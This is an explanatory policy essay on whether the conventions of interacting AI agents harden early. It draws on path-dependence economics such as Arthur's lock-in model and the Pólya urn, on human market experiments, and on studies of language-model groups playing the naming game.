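# How early the collective behaviour of AI systems becomes hard to change, and how long policymakers have to shape it

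## What it would mean for AI behaviour to become fixed early

AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps, using software tools and often dealing with other agents. When many agents deal with one another, patterns appear in how they bargain, divide work and pass messages. Some researchers and policy analysts think these patterns will soon settle and become hard to change, which would leave governments little time to influence them. The idea draws on older work in economics and sociology on why keyboard layouts, railway gauges and manners outlast the reasons for them, but it is an open question whether it applies to AI agents.

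Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives a small example of such dealings. In December 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, set up a market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled in a channel of the office messaging system. Anthropic gave them no set procedure for negotiating, and no human could step in once trading began. They struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. In one, the seller's agent asked for about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair, the buyer's agent offered $55, the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they settled on $65. The employees later exchanged the goods in person.

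The agents split the difference, though no market rule required it. People do this when they haggle, and the models learned from text that people wrote. The habit is trivial, but suppose millions of agents came to expect it. An agent that opened with its honest price would then lose money, so every agent would have reason to open high. Anyone who preferred a market with honest opening prices would have to change every agent's behaviour at once.

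### Models, agents, conventions and protocols

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Further training adapts it to answer questions and follow instructions. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model joined to an ordinary program that keeps the model running over time and on task. An essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) emphasises agents' ability to take a broad goal, plan how to reach it, and deal with online services, physical infrastructure and other agents for long periods without a person involved.

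A convention is a shared way of acting that each agent follows because the others do, even though another way would have worked as well. Driving on the left is an example. A protocol is a written technical specification of how agents exchange messages with tools or with one another. For example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. A protocol can specify the format of an offer without specifying whether an agent should split the difference.

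Collective behaviour is a pattern in how a population of interacting AI systems behaves, and it may not appear when any one of them is tested alone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a clear example. Agents had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity, and with no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. One agent checking that often would probably have been a nuisance at worst. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of interacting agents is one of the main influences on what a group does, and that its effects do not grow in proportion to it. A regulator who tests models one at a time could therefore miss the collective patterns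 that may be becoming fixed.

### Three layers

Arguments about early fixing tend to run together three things that change in different ways.

Conventions between agents are unwritten. They depend on what the models have learned and on any record of past dealings the agents can read. Protocols are documents that software is built on. Human habits and rules surround both, such as what users expect, the assumptions in contracts, and whom a court holds liable. The bicycle sale involved all three. Splitting the difference was a convention. The posting system and its fixed way of recording a deal served the role a protocol would serve in a larger market. The $65 changed hands because Anthropic had promised that people would honour what their agents agreed, a human rule that could easily have been different.

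The human layer is currently the thinnest. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, point out that norms, reputation and law give people reasons for restraint, and that agents have no such "social fabric" yet. In their example, a hundred fishing boats hear a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer will turn back next time. Rules are starting to form piecemeal. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that before sending its own agents out to bargain, Anthropic has been consulting law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the other side. In August 2026 the Australian government published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for organisations whose agents work across company boundaries.

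The layers should be considered separately because evidence about one may reveal little about another. A developer might remove a convention by training the next model differently, but replacing a protocol requires everyone who built software on it to move too. Human habits can outlive both. SIPRI's essay mentions an experiment in which groups of language models formed conventions without central direction, and closes by warning that safety measures are costly to add once a technology is in broad use. Both points may well be right. But the expense of refitting a widely used product doesn't show how hard it is to change a convention among agents, which could be much easier or harder.

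### Path dependence, lock-in and hardening

Path dependence means that the same starting conditions can lead to different lasting outcomes, depending on the order of early events. Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it would take too much effort or money, or require too many parties to move at once, whether or not a better state exists. Hardening means that a pattern becomes more difficult to change over time. A pattern can have any of these properties without the others.

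Railway gauge has all of them. In the late 1820s the engineer George Stephenson gave the Liverpool and Manchester Railway the track width he knew from coal tramways, four feet eight and a half inches. Other British lines copied it, and then much of Europe and North America did. Railways in Spain, Russia and India run on wider track, so trains don't require Stephenson's width. An engineer who had grown up around different tramways might well have set a different standard. A railway that changed its gauge today would cut itself off from its neighbours' trains, and each new mile of line has made the change more expensive.

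Some shared behaviour comes from the model that agents run on rather than from their history together. When Anthropic set 30 agents to build a computer game together, all running on the same model and starting at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch of the code named "mvp-game-loop". In a separate writing exercise with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". The agents had little or no chance to copy one another, and the same title came back when the experimenters started afresh, so almost any history would have produced these patterns, even though they look like conventions from outside. Acting early has no special value against such patterns. Changing the first week's events would not remove them, and retraining the model should work about as well in the fifth year as in the first, unless other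 things have come to rely on them in the meantime.

Some patterns last a long time but remain easy to change, so age alone is poor evidence of lock-in. American printers put the full stop inside the closing quotation mark, by the usual account because the taller mark shielded the small, fragile piece of metal type. The custom has continued after metal type disappeared because hardly anyone minds it. A publisher who dislikes it can change the house style tomorrow without waiting for any other publisher, and readers will cope.

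Someone who notices a uniform habit among agents in 2026 cannot tell just by looking whether it resembles the gauge, the story title or the full stop, and the right response is quite different for each.

### Why the question comes up now

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, have stated the question most systematically. They classify economies of AI agents by how they arise and by how permeable their boundary with the human economy is. An intentional economy is built for a purpose, while an emergent one grows up as a by-product of people adopting agents. Their worry about permeable boundaries comes from the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading programs helped set off a sudden collapse in share prices. A similar failure among agents could spill over into ordinary commerce.

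"Virtual Agent Economies" assumes that, unless something changes, a vast agent economy will emerge by accident and be permeable, meaning closely connected to the human economy. The paper argues that this is hard to avoid because no single actor controls how permeable the boundary is. It results from everyone's choices together, so changing it means solving a collective action problem. Still, the paper sees "an opportunity to architect the rules and incentives" today. One of its proposals is an auction in which every user's agent receives the same amount of a special currency, so that users have equal purchasing power. The paper concedes that a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly.

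The distinction between designed and accidental economies is useful, but it is less clear in practice. Anthropic designed its office market, choosing the venue, the budgets and the order in which agents took turns, but the haggling emerged without being designed. Policymakers likewise have to choose between design and accident separately for each layer of a market, such as its rules and the agents' behaviour. They could write a careful protocol and still get whatever bargaining habits the models already have.

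SIPRI's 2025 essay is blunter about timing, calling the early stages of a technology "critical windows of opportunity" that can close very quickly. It also describes agents as limited, for the moment, to fairly simple jobs such as managing calendars and booking flights. That description soon became outdated, which lends some support to the essay's urgency.

### The argument in five premises

Laid out in full, the case for acting early runs like this:

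1. Several stable outcomes are possible for how AI agents behave together.
2. Early events choose between them.
3. Changing the outcome grows costlier with time.
4. This happens faster than policy moves.
5. Policymakers can recognise a better outcome and bring it about in time.

Policymakers should act early, while an intervention can still change the outcome at an acceptable cost.

The full argument needs all five premises. A reader who gave each an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together about a 33% chance. That figure is unreliable because the premises are surely not independent, and precautions that take little money or effort may be worth taking at much lower odds. But the calculation shows why even strong evidence for one or two premises falls well short of establishing the conclusion.

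Researchers can test whether several outcomes are possible by starting the same population many times and seeing whether it ends up in different places. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) comes close to this design. Employees in six offices each sent an agent to trade a book, and the researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The choice of model affected how agents fared in negotiation more than the instructions did, which hints that some of what looks like the character of a market comes from the model, as with the story title. The earlier office market also ran in four parallel versions, two of them with the same model behind every agent. Anthropic repeated each set-up to keep chance from distorting its comparison between models. A study of lock-in would instead examine the effects of chance, to see whether two markets with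 the same people, goods and model develop different habits. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than its own did, since they will have different backgrounds and different makers, so laboratory groups may show fewer outcomes than the world would.

To show that early events determine the outcome, an experimenter has to change something early, hold the AI model fixed, and see whether the difference lasts. Economists can't rerun history this way, so they rely on formal models in which each adoption of a technology makes the next more likely, and they still disagree about real cases. The VHS video format may have beaten Betamax because rental shops stocked the tapes that most customers could already play. Or it may have won because it recorded for longer, in which case it would have won even if Betamax had taken an early lead.

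To show that a pattern of behaviour becomes harder to change as it ages, researchers need to compare attempts to change it, or similar patterns, at different ages. A late attempt that failed is weak evidence if an early attempt would also have failed. The difficulty also has to be measured differently at each layer, by the number of agents that must switch together, the amount of software to rewrite, or the number of contracts to redraft.

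The claim about speed compares how quickly AI behaviour becomes hard to change with how quickly policymakers act, and so far people have mostly measured only the second. Products in which different people's agents interact are already available. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) lists a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents fill one group food order, Slack channels where agents from different companies work alongside a team, and OpenAI's "dots", which give each person an agent in a space shared with teammates. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal and policy frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", and the Australian framework came four months later. Products are plainly ahead of rules, but that doesn't make them hard to change. A single software update could change how agents share a food order, even after a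 year of use.

The office market also bears on whether policymakers would recognise a better outcome. In two of the four versions of the experiment, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic did not tell them this. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model received $2.68 more on average and buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants did not notice the difference, and on a seven-point scale with 4 as the fair midpoint, they rated the two models' deals 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had each model once across those two versions, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively would not have made up for a weaker model, since it had no statistically significant effect. If a pattern like this took hold in a real market,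 regulators would receive few complaints and would have to measure outcomes themselves to detect it.

Measuring takes time, and so does working out what should replace a bad pattern. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised pilot schemes, followed by limited and gradual rollouts that proceed only with the support of everyone affected. This is a sensible way to learn which rules work, but it is slow. Its findings may well come too late to use if agent behaviour becomes fixed within a year or two, though there is much less reason to hurry if that takes decades.

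## How early adoption decides a lasting outcome

How long agents' habits take to settle, whether a year or several decades, depends on what makes them settle. The best-known mechanism in economics is increasing returns, where an option becomes more worth choosing as more people choose it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, introduces it with an island where cars arrive more or less all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first, drivers use both sides. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the other drivers adopt it too, and an event as small as a dog running into the road at the right moment might have decided which side that was.

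W. Brian Arthur, then an economist at Stanford, turned this picture into a model with exact answers. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), became famous and has over 13,000 citations, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

### Two technologies and two kinds of buyer

In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, each when an old machine wears out, and each picks A or B and keeps it. Half of them (R-buyers) have a natural taste for A, and the other half (S-buyers) for B. They also gain from earlier purchases, because a technology improves as people use it. Arthur writes the payoffs in letters, but they are easier to follow with invented numbers:

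| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-buyer | $95 + $10 for each earlier buyer of A | $10 for each earlier buyer of B |
| S-buyer | $10 for each earlier buyer of A | $95 + $10 for each earlier buyer of B |

If the first buyer is an R-buyer, A is worth $95 to them and B is worth nothing, so they take A. If an S-buyer comes next, A is now worth $10 to them and B is worth $95, so they take B. While the two technologies are roughly level, all buyers follow their own taste, and only the order in which they arrive is random. To someone who knew every payoff but not that order, each choice would look like a coin toss. A's lead, meaning its buyers minus B's, rises by one with each R-buyer and falls by one with each S-buyer. Mathematicians call this a random walk.

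If a run of R-buyers puts A ten ahead, A's extra users are worth $100 to the next S-buyer. That outweighs the S-buyer's $95 preference for B, so the S-buyer takes A. Each purchase of A widens the lead, so everyone afterwards buys A too, whatever their taste. The same happens with B if A falls ten behind. Arthur calls each of these points an absorbing barrier, because the walk can't come back from it. The barrier is the first whole number above the taste gap divided by the gain from each earlier buyer. Here, 95 divided by 10 is 9.5, so the barrier is a lead of ten.

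With equal numbers of R and S, the walk is certain to reach one of the barriers eventually, but nobody can predict which. Every run starts with zero buyers for each technology, so runs differ only in what happens afterwards. The winner need not be the better technology, because the walk does not depend on how good either would be in the long run.

The model also measures how much harder the outcome becomes to change as A's lead grows. When the lead has just reached ten, a subsidy of a little over $5 would persuade the next S-buyer to choose B instead of A. A hundred sales later, the lead is 110 and an S-buyer would need more than $1,005. Arthur warns that subsidies in such a market put policy on a "razor-edge", because a small subsidy does nothing for the excluded technology and a large one can drive out the dominant technology instead.

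Before the walk reaches a barrier, A's chance of winning rises in a straight line with its lead, from 50% when the two are level to 55% at a lead of one and 95% at a lead of nine. A government that bought five units of B would cut A's chances by 25 percentage points whether the two were level or A were three ahead. Acting at the very start therefore has no greater effect in this model than acting later, but the walk may end before a government that waits has acted. At a lead of nine, it lasts only 19 more purchases on average.

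### Counting in interactions

A random walk that starts level takes *k*² steps on average to reach a lead of *k* in either direction, so reaching a barrier of ten takes about 100 adoptions. At one adoption a day, that is over three months, about as long as a short public consultation. At one a second, it is under two minutes. The model therefore gives the number of interactions before an outcome hardens, but not how long they take. If each deal counted as an adoption, the 186 deals in Anthropic's office market would be enough, on average, to reach a barrier of 13.

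Individual runs vary widely around the average. With a barrier of ten, about one run in seven ends within 30 adoptions, while roughly 3 in 100 last beyond 300. Because the average grows with the square of the barrier, an analyst who misjudged the pull from earlier buyers by a factor of two would get the timing wrong by a factor of four. If each earlier buyer were worth $20 instead of $10, a lead of five would decide the outcome, after an average of 25 adoptions. If each were worth $5, it would take a lead of 20 and about 400 adoptions.

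When the barrier is high, a market can run out of buyers before it locks in. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, simulated 20 markets, each with a barrier of 30 and 500 buyers. Only three locked in, which is unsurprising because reaching a barrier of 30 takes 900 adoptions on average.

This assumes that the two tastes are equally common. When they aren't, chance matters much less, according to the formula in an online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*. If 55% of buyers prefer A and the barriers are at ten, A wins about 88% of the time. If 60% prefer A, it wins about 98% of the time. Higher barriers favour the majority further, because more people buy before a barrier is reached and their choices are more likely to reflect the majority taste. Early luck decides the outcome only when tastes are close to balanced or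 the barriers are low.

Arthur also considered a market with only one type of buyer. The first buyer chooses the technology they all prefer, which gives later buyers even more reason to choose it, so no one adopts the rival. The outcome is locked in from the first purchase, but it results from the buyers' shared preference rather than chance. This case matters for AI agents because many of them run on the same few models. A population of near-identical agents may settle just as quickly, and the remedy would be to change the model, as with the recurring story title. The figure of 100 adoptions applies to mixed populations whose members have opposing preferences.

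The step from the model to agents needs several further assumptions. In the model:

- every buyer responds to the full tally of earlier choices;
- a choice, once made, is permanent;
- nobody holds off to see which technology will win;
- nobody owns either technology or promotes it;
- the gain from each extra user never runs out.

Roedenbeck and Nothnagel think some departures from this matter little. A sponsor, for instance, only moves the barriers closer. They are right to be less satisfied with setting the barrier at a fixed number of buyers, because a lead of ten is overwhelming when 20 people have bought but hardly noticeable when 10,000 have. If buyers cared about market share instead, a late lead of ten would change nothing. Arthur acknowledges that the two technologies can share the market if the gains level off as a technology matures.

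The assumption about the tally is probably the weakest one for AI agents. An agent that bargains with a stranger and keeps no record adds nothing to any count that later agents can see. A million such bargains an hour could leave the population's behaviour unchanged. An interaction contributes to hardening only if its result reaches later agents, through shared memory, public listings, reputation scores or the text that developers use to train the next model. There could be far fewer of these interactions than messages sent, and a company's traffic figures don't show how many there are. The assumption that choices are permanent is also doubtful, because an agent, unlike a buyer of machinery, can choose again in its next conversation.

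Lock-in is permanent in Arthur's model. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) extended the model to study how lock-in could end, and argued that it ends only if a third selecting force, besides the market and the technology, upsets the balance. Regulation is an obvious candidate for that third force.

### Shares that stick without a winner

Early events can have lasting effects without producing a single winner. The standard illustration is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the first ball drawn is red, the next is twice as likely to be red as blue. The share of red balls swings about at first and then settles. Before the first draw, every final share from nearly none to nearly all is equally likely.

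The urn's final mix becomes harder to change with each draw. If the urn holds ten balls, seven of them red, the final share of red will probably be around 70%, but the typical error on that forecast is 14 percentage points, and there is about a 9% chance that blue ends up ahead. With 70 red balls out of 100, the typical error is under 5 points and blue has almost no chance of ending up ahead. Adding five blue balls to the urn of ten would raise blue's share from 30% to 53%, while adding five to an urn of 1,000 with the same mix would raise it only to 30.3%.

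So the urn supports the idea that acting early takes less effort much better than Arthur's model does. In Arthur's model, a push of a given size has the same effect at any time before the barrier, and after it small pushes have no effect. In the urn, the effect of a push shrinks steadily as the balls accumulate, and there is no point at which it suddenly becomes too late to act. The urn also ends in a mixture. If agents copied whichever bargaining habit they had most recently met, a market might end with 70% of them splitting the difference and 30% doing something else, and stay there. A regulator looking for a dominant convention would find none, but the shares would still be hard to change.

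Early purchases have no lasting effect on market shares when popularity brings no advantage. If earlier purchases didn't affect later buyers, R-buyers would always take A and S-buyers would always take B. After 10,000 purchases, one technology would typically lead by about 100, which is a market share of 50.5%. Arthur calls such a process ergodic, meaning that different sequences of small events almost surely lead to the same market shares. If popularity makes an option worse, market shares tend even more strongly towards an even split. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites. Buyers then turn to whichever technology is behind, so no lead can grow very large. Agents competing for the same cheap supplier or the same quiet hour on a server are in much the same position, and policymakers can leave such patterns alone for years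 and still be able to change them.

### When an accident is worth preventing

When early events decide a lasting outcome, that does not necessarily mean anyone should interfere. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence that people often treat as one.

First-degree path dependence does no harm. A man who parts his hair on the left one morning may do so for life and be no worse off. Second-degree path dependence leads to an outcome that people later regret, though nobody could have known better when they chose. Third-degree path dependence leads to a bad outcome that was avoidable, because somebody knew, or could have found out, that another path was better, and there was a workable way to take it. Video recorders illustrate all three. If VHS and Betamax were equally good, VHS's win was first-degree. If Betamax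 turned out to be better in ways that early customers couldn't foresee, it was second-degree. If most customers already preferred Betamax but each failed to realise that the others did too, it was third-degree.

Only the third degree supports intervention on its own. In the first, intervention would gain nothing. In the second, a regulator would have known no more than anyone else, and might have made the same mistake with more power to impose it. People who warn about lock-in often show that early choices last, which is easy to do, and then simply assume that those choices were avoidable errors.

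Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare, and they use one of Arthur's examples to argue this. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster. If every user's payoff depends on the final number of users, B is the better choice once there are more than 30. Arthur assumes each adopter takes the higher payoff available at the time, so everyone ends up with A. But if adopters know how the payoffs grow, they can foresee that B will be better and choose it from the start. If nobody knows, the mistake wasn't avoidable. If only a few people know, they can make money by organising the switch.

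To show how, Liebowitz and Margolis treat A and B as two towns, each with a single landowner, and suppose that 100 firms will eventually settle. The landowner in A could profitably spend up to 1,450 to attract the early firms. The landowner in B could outbid that by spending up to 2,090, because B will create more wealth and the landowner will recover the money through rents.

This argument works well for things that somebody owns, but it is weaker for an unwritten convention. Nobody owns honest opening prices, so nobody can subsidise the first few honest agents and collect the gains later. A developer whose model runs a large share of all agents comes closest to the landowner's position, and might find it worthwhile to train a better habit into all of them at once. If there were several developers of similar size, each would pay for a change that mostly helped the others' customers.

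Their definition also relies heavily on the word "workable". If organising a switch costs more than it brings in, they count staying put as the efficient choice. But that cost depends partly on which institutions exist. A standards body or regulator able to bring a few developers together could lower the cost enough to make a switch worthwhile, so that a merely unfortunate pattern becomes an avoidable one.

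Second-degree path dependence can justify paying to learn sooner, which is more modest than choosing a winner. In a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan, which Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, each trial of a technology improves it and reveals how good it is, and buyers may settle on the worse of two technologies. A planner who considered the benefits of experimenting might avoid this. Pilot schemes like those Tomašev and colleagues recommend for agent markets have the same rationale.

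### Two experiments with people

Nobody can rerun the history of a real market, but two research groups ran many small trials with volunteers. Their results seem at first to conflict.

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands. They recruited 14,341 people, most of them through a site popular with American teenagers, and ran the experiment in two versions. In each version, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. Visitors chose which songs to listen to, rated them, and could download them free. The first version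 showed the songs in a grid in random order, and the second listed them in a single column with the most popular at the top.

In both versions, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider in all eight worlds than among the independent listeners, who chose without seeing the counts. A song's success also varied between worlds by more than chance differences between groups of listeners could explain. Both effects were stronger when the site ranked songs by popularity. Quality, which the researchers measured by a song's success among the independent listeners, still had some effect. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

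The differences between worlds did not fade as more people arrived. Salganik and colleagues' measure of unpredictability stayed fairly stable, and they doubted that more visitors would have changed the result much. At the scale of the experiment, this looks more like Pólya's urn than Arthur's market, since early downloads had a lasting effect on the songs' shares but no song got all the downloads. Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the experiment with 2,930 people of quite different ages and tastes and got similar results.

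Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, looked for the kind of trap that Liebowitz and Margolis consider rare. Their subjects chose repeatedly between two platforms, each of which charged an access fee and became more valuable as others joined. The experimenters set the payoffs, so they knew which platform was worse. In some markets, only the worse platform was available for the first third of the market's life. In others it arrived second, which might have given it the appeal of novelty. In all 60 markets, the subjects converged on the better platform, whether its fee was the higher or the lower of the two.

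In his Marginal Revolution post *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), the economist Tyler Cowen answered with a plain no. Hossain and Morgan also found it "striking" how few modern examples there are of inferior platforms winning, according to a 2010 summary by HKUST, Hossain's university. But Bozzo (2009) objected that the experiment lacked increasing returns in the sense the economist Paul David meant in his much-disputed account of the QWERTY keyboard, so it was no surprise that the subjects did not get stuck.

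A replication found a more damaging problem. Heggedal and Helland (2012) first reproduced the near-perfect convergence on the better platform, then raised what players earned when the group failed to agree on a platform. The convergence disappeared, even though the change didn't affect which platform paid more when everyone joined it or which was the safer choice. In a later version of the work, they found that a head start for the worse platform did reduce the group's earnings. The original record of 60 good outcomes out of 60 therefore seems to depend a good deal on one particular set of payoffs.

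Differences between the two designs explain most of the apparent conflict. Visitors to the song market gained nothing by agreeing with other people, and what counted as a good song was a matter of taste. They took part only once, so nobody came back to correct the early downloads. Hossain and Morgan's subjects gained by ending up together, knew what each platform paid, and could change their minds in the next round. When one person moved to the better platform, the others had a reason to follow. The strong incentive to coordinate thus made the head start easier to overcome, because everyone wanted to end up on the better platform together.

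Hossain and Morgan also tested only platforms of unequal quality. If the platforms had been equally good, the group would presumably still have converged on one, and the head start might well have determined which. That would be first-degree path dependence, as complete as any in Arthur's model but harmless. The song market can't show third-degree path dependence either, because when a song did well in one world and badly in another, neither outcome was clearly a mistake.

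AI agents share features with both groups of people. Like the platform subjects, they can choose again at every encounter and often gain by matching each other, as they do in experiments where language models must agree on a name. Whether they escape a bad convention probably depends on whether they, or the people they act for, can tell that it is bad. The employees in Anthropic's office market couldn't tell that a weaker model was getting them worse prices. People in that position don't see a better platform to move to, even if they are free to move.

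## How groups of AI agents settle on conventions

Researchers usually study how language models agree on a name by having them play the naming game. The game dates from the 1990s, when computer scientists used it to show how speakers could come to share a vocabulary without anyone in charge, and later researchers ran it with human volunteers. It is a good test of path dependence because the names are arbitrary, and small early events should matter most when nothing else favours one outcome.

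### The game, move by move

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents and ten single-letter names. A program repeatedly draws two agents at random. Each sees the ten letters in shuffled order and picks one without knowing the other's pick. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent then learns what the other picked. The program records each agent's last five rounds, with both picks and the points, and puts this record in the agent's prompt the next time it plays.

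In the prompt, each agent's goal is to score as many points as possible. The prompt describes a game against a single "Player 2" and never mentions a group, although the partner usually changes from one round to the next. The agents therefore have a reason to match their current partner but not to seek agreement across the group.

If an agent picks F and its partner picks J, both lose 50 points. In its next round, the first agent will probably try J because its last partner used it. If the new partner also picks J, both gain 100 points, and the agent will almost certainly pick J again. Ashery and colleagues measured this behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1 model, with only two letters to choose from. An agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after one success and switched 97.3% of the time after one failure.

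These habits alone would not bring a group to agreement. When an agent that uses F meets one that uses J and each switches to the other's letter, the number of agents using F stays the same. Consensus has to come from how agents respond to the rest of the five-round record and from occasional departures from these habits, so small quirks in how a model responds to a mixed record can have a large effect on the group.

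### Agreement, and a bias that no single agent shows

Ashery and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same model for every agent in a group. Several letters were about equally popular at first, but the groups then settled on one. This took no more than about 15 rounds of the whole group with every model except Llama 2, the weakest of the four. If a round means as many pairings as there are agents, as in the same research group's later work, that is 360 pairings, or about 30 for each agent. Groups of 200 agents reached consensus in a similar number of rounds, and groups that chose from all 26 letters also reached consensus.

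The winning letter differed from run to run, as path dependence predicts. But some letters won more often than others, partly because individual agents preferred them. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups settled on A, the letter most agents picked on their first move.

A skew also appeared where single agents had no initial preference. Choosing between only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory picked M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. By its third round, it picked M 56.3% of the time. The cause was an asymmetry in how the model responded to a history of mismatches. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, the agent chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas a model that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q 85% of the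 time.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a group had agreed, it kept its letter for as long as the researchers left it alone. They then added committed agents, which always pick the other letter. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that gets everyone else to switch. If ordinary agents copied their last partner, one committed agent would eventually be enough, because it would keep converting others without ever switching itself. A record of past successes makes ordinary agents slower to switch.

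Ashery and colleagues found critical masses from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48 using Llama 3, with a memory of only three rounds. The 67% was 16 agents in a group of 24 using Llama 2, which is a majority. Some of the gap may reflect these different set-ups, but the letter also mattered within a single model. Dislodging the letter that groups tended to reach from a fresh start took a larger share of committed agents, and some Llama 3.1 groups that began on the less favoured letter abandoned it with no committed agents present. Similar experiments with people point to a critical mass of about 25%.

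Once all the agents in a group share a convention, a single agent that persistently departs from it can sometimes end the consensus, while in other cases the consensus survives opposition from half the group. The number of agents that follow a convention therefore does not show how hard it would be to change.

### Larger groups leave less to chance

If the winning letter varies between runs, early events influence the outcome, and a policymaker might hope to influence it too by intervening early. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, which has the same first author, suggests that early intervention is less likely to work in larger groups.

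The researchers had agents choose between two words instead of ten letters, using eleven pairs with social meaning, such as "her" and "his". They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. Running a language model for every move in a very large group would take too much computation, so the researchers simulated the agents' choices. With two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 different records of past rounds. The researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing either word for every record, and the simulated agents chose according to those probabilities. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports groups of up to a million agents.

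The shortcut seems sound. In a check with a three-round memory, Phi-4's simulated and real choices differed significantly for 4 of the 64 possible records, where chance alone would produce about three.

In small groups, either word could win. As the groups grew, one word won more and more often, until every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. The researchers call this the strong word and the other the weak word. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the strong word was "African". It won 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and essentially all with 1,000.

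The group size at which chance stopped mattering ranged from two agents, for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", to around 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". In a few cases, groups didn't settle on one word. Large Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more", for example, kept using both.

A group can settle on a different word from the one its agents favour individually. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", even though the models had nearly identical individual tendencies. So nobody could have predicted the outcome by testing one agent, even though it was almost certain once the group was large enough.

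In groups of intermediate size, the typical time to consensus grew with the logarithm of the number of agents, so going from 100 agents to 1,000 added about as many rounds as going from ten to 100. Timing therefore depends much more on how often each agent deals with others than on how many agents there are.

### Why a stable outcome may never happen

In many cases, the weak word could last even in a large group. The reason involves basins of attraction, which are the sets of starting points from which a system ends up in particular states. If a ridge separates two valleys, a ball at the bottom of either one will roll back after a small push. But a ball that always starts on the same slope will always end up in the same valley.

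In the naming game, the ball's position is the mix of records that agents hold. Suppose, to simplify, that only the share of agents using each word matters, and that the ridge lies at 35%. A group in which more than 35% of agents start with "African" moves to "African", and any other group moves to "White". If each agent makes its first choice by tossing a coin, the expected share starting with "African" is 50%, which is above the ridge. A small group can still start below the ridge by luck, but this becomes very unlikely as the group gets larger.

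| Agents | Runs ending on "White", GPT-4o | Chance of starting on the "White" side, invented ridge at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 28.0% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | under 0.5% | effectively zero |

The invented example is simpler than the real process, in which chance can also turn a group towards a different convention after the first choices. But both follow the same pattern, because random differences between agents average out in a large group, and the group then moves towards the convention its starting position favours.

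The full calculation tracks the share of agents holding each possible record. Write *x*ₖ for the share with record *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) for the chance that an agent with record *i* has record *k* after meeting an agent with record *j*. Then, in a very large group,

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term counts agents that leave record *k* as their memories update, and the second counts agents that arrive at it. When every agent uses the same word, the two terms cancel, so that state is a fixed point. To find out whether it is stable, the researchers calculated a number for each state that is negative if small disturbances shrink and positive if they grow.

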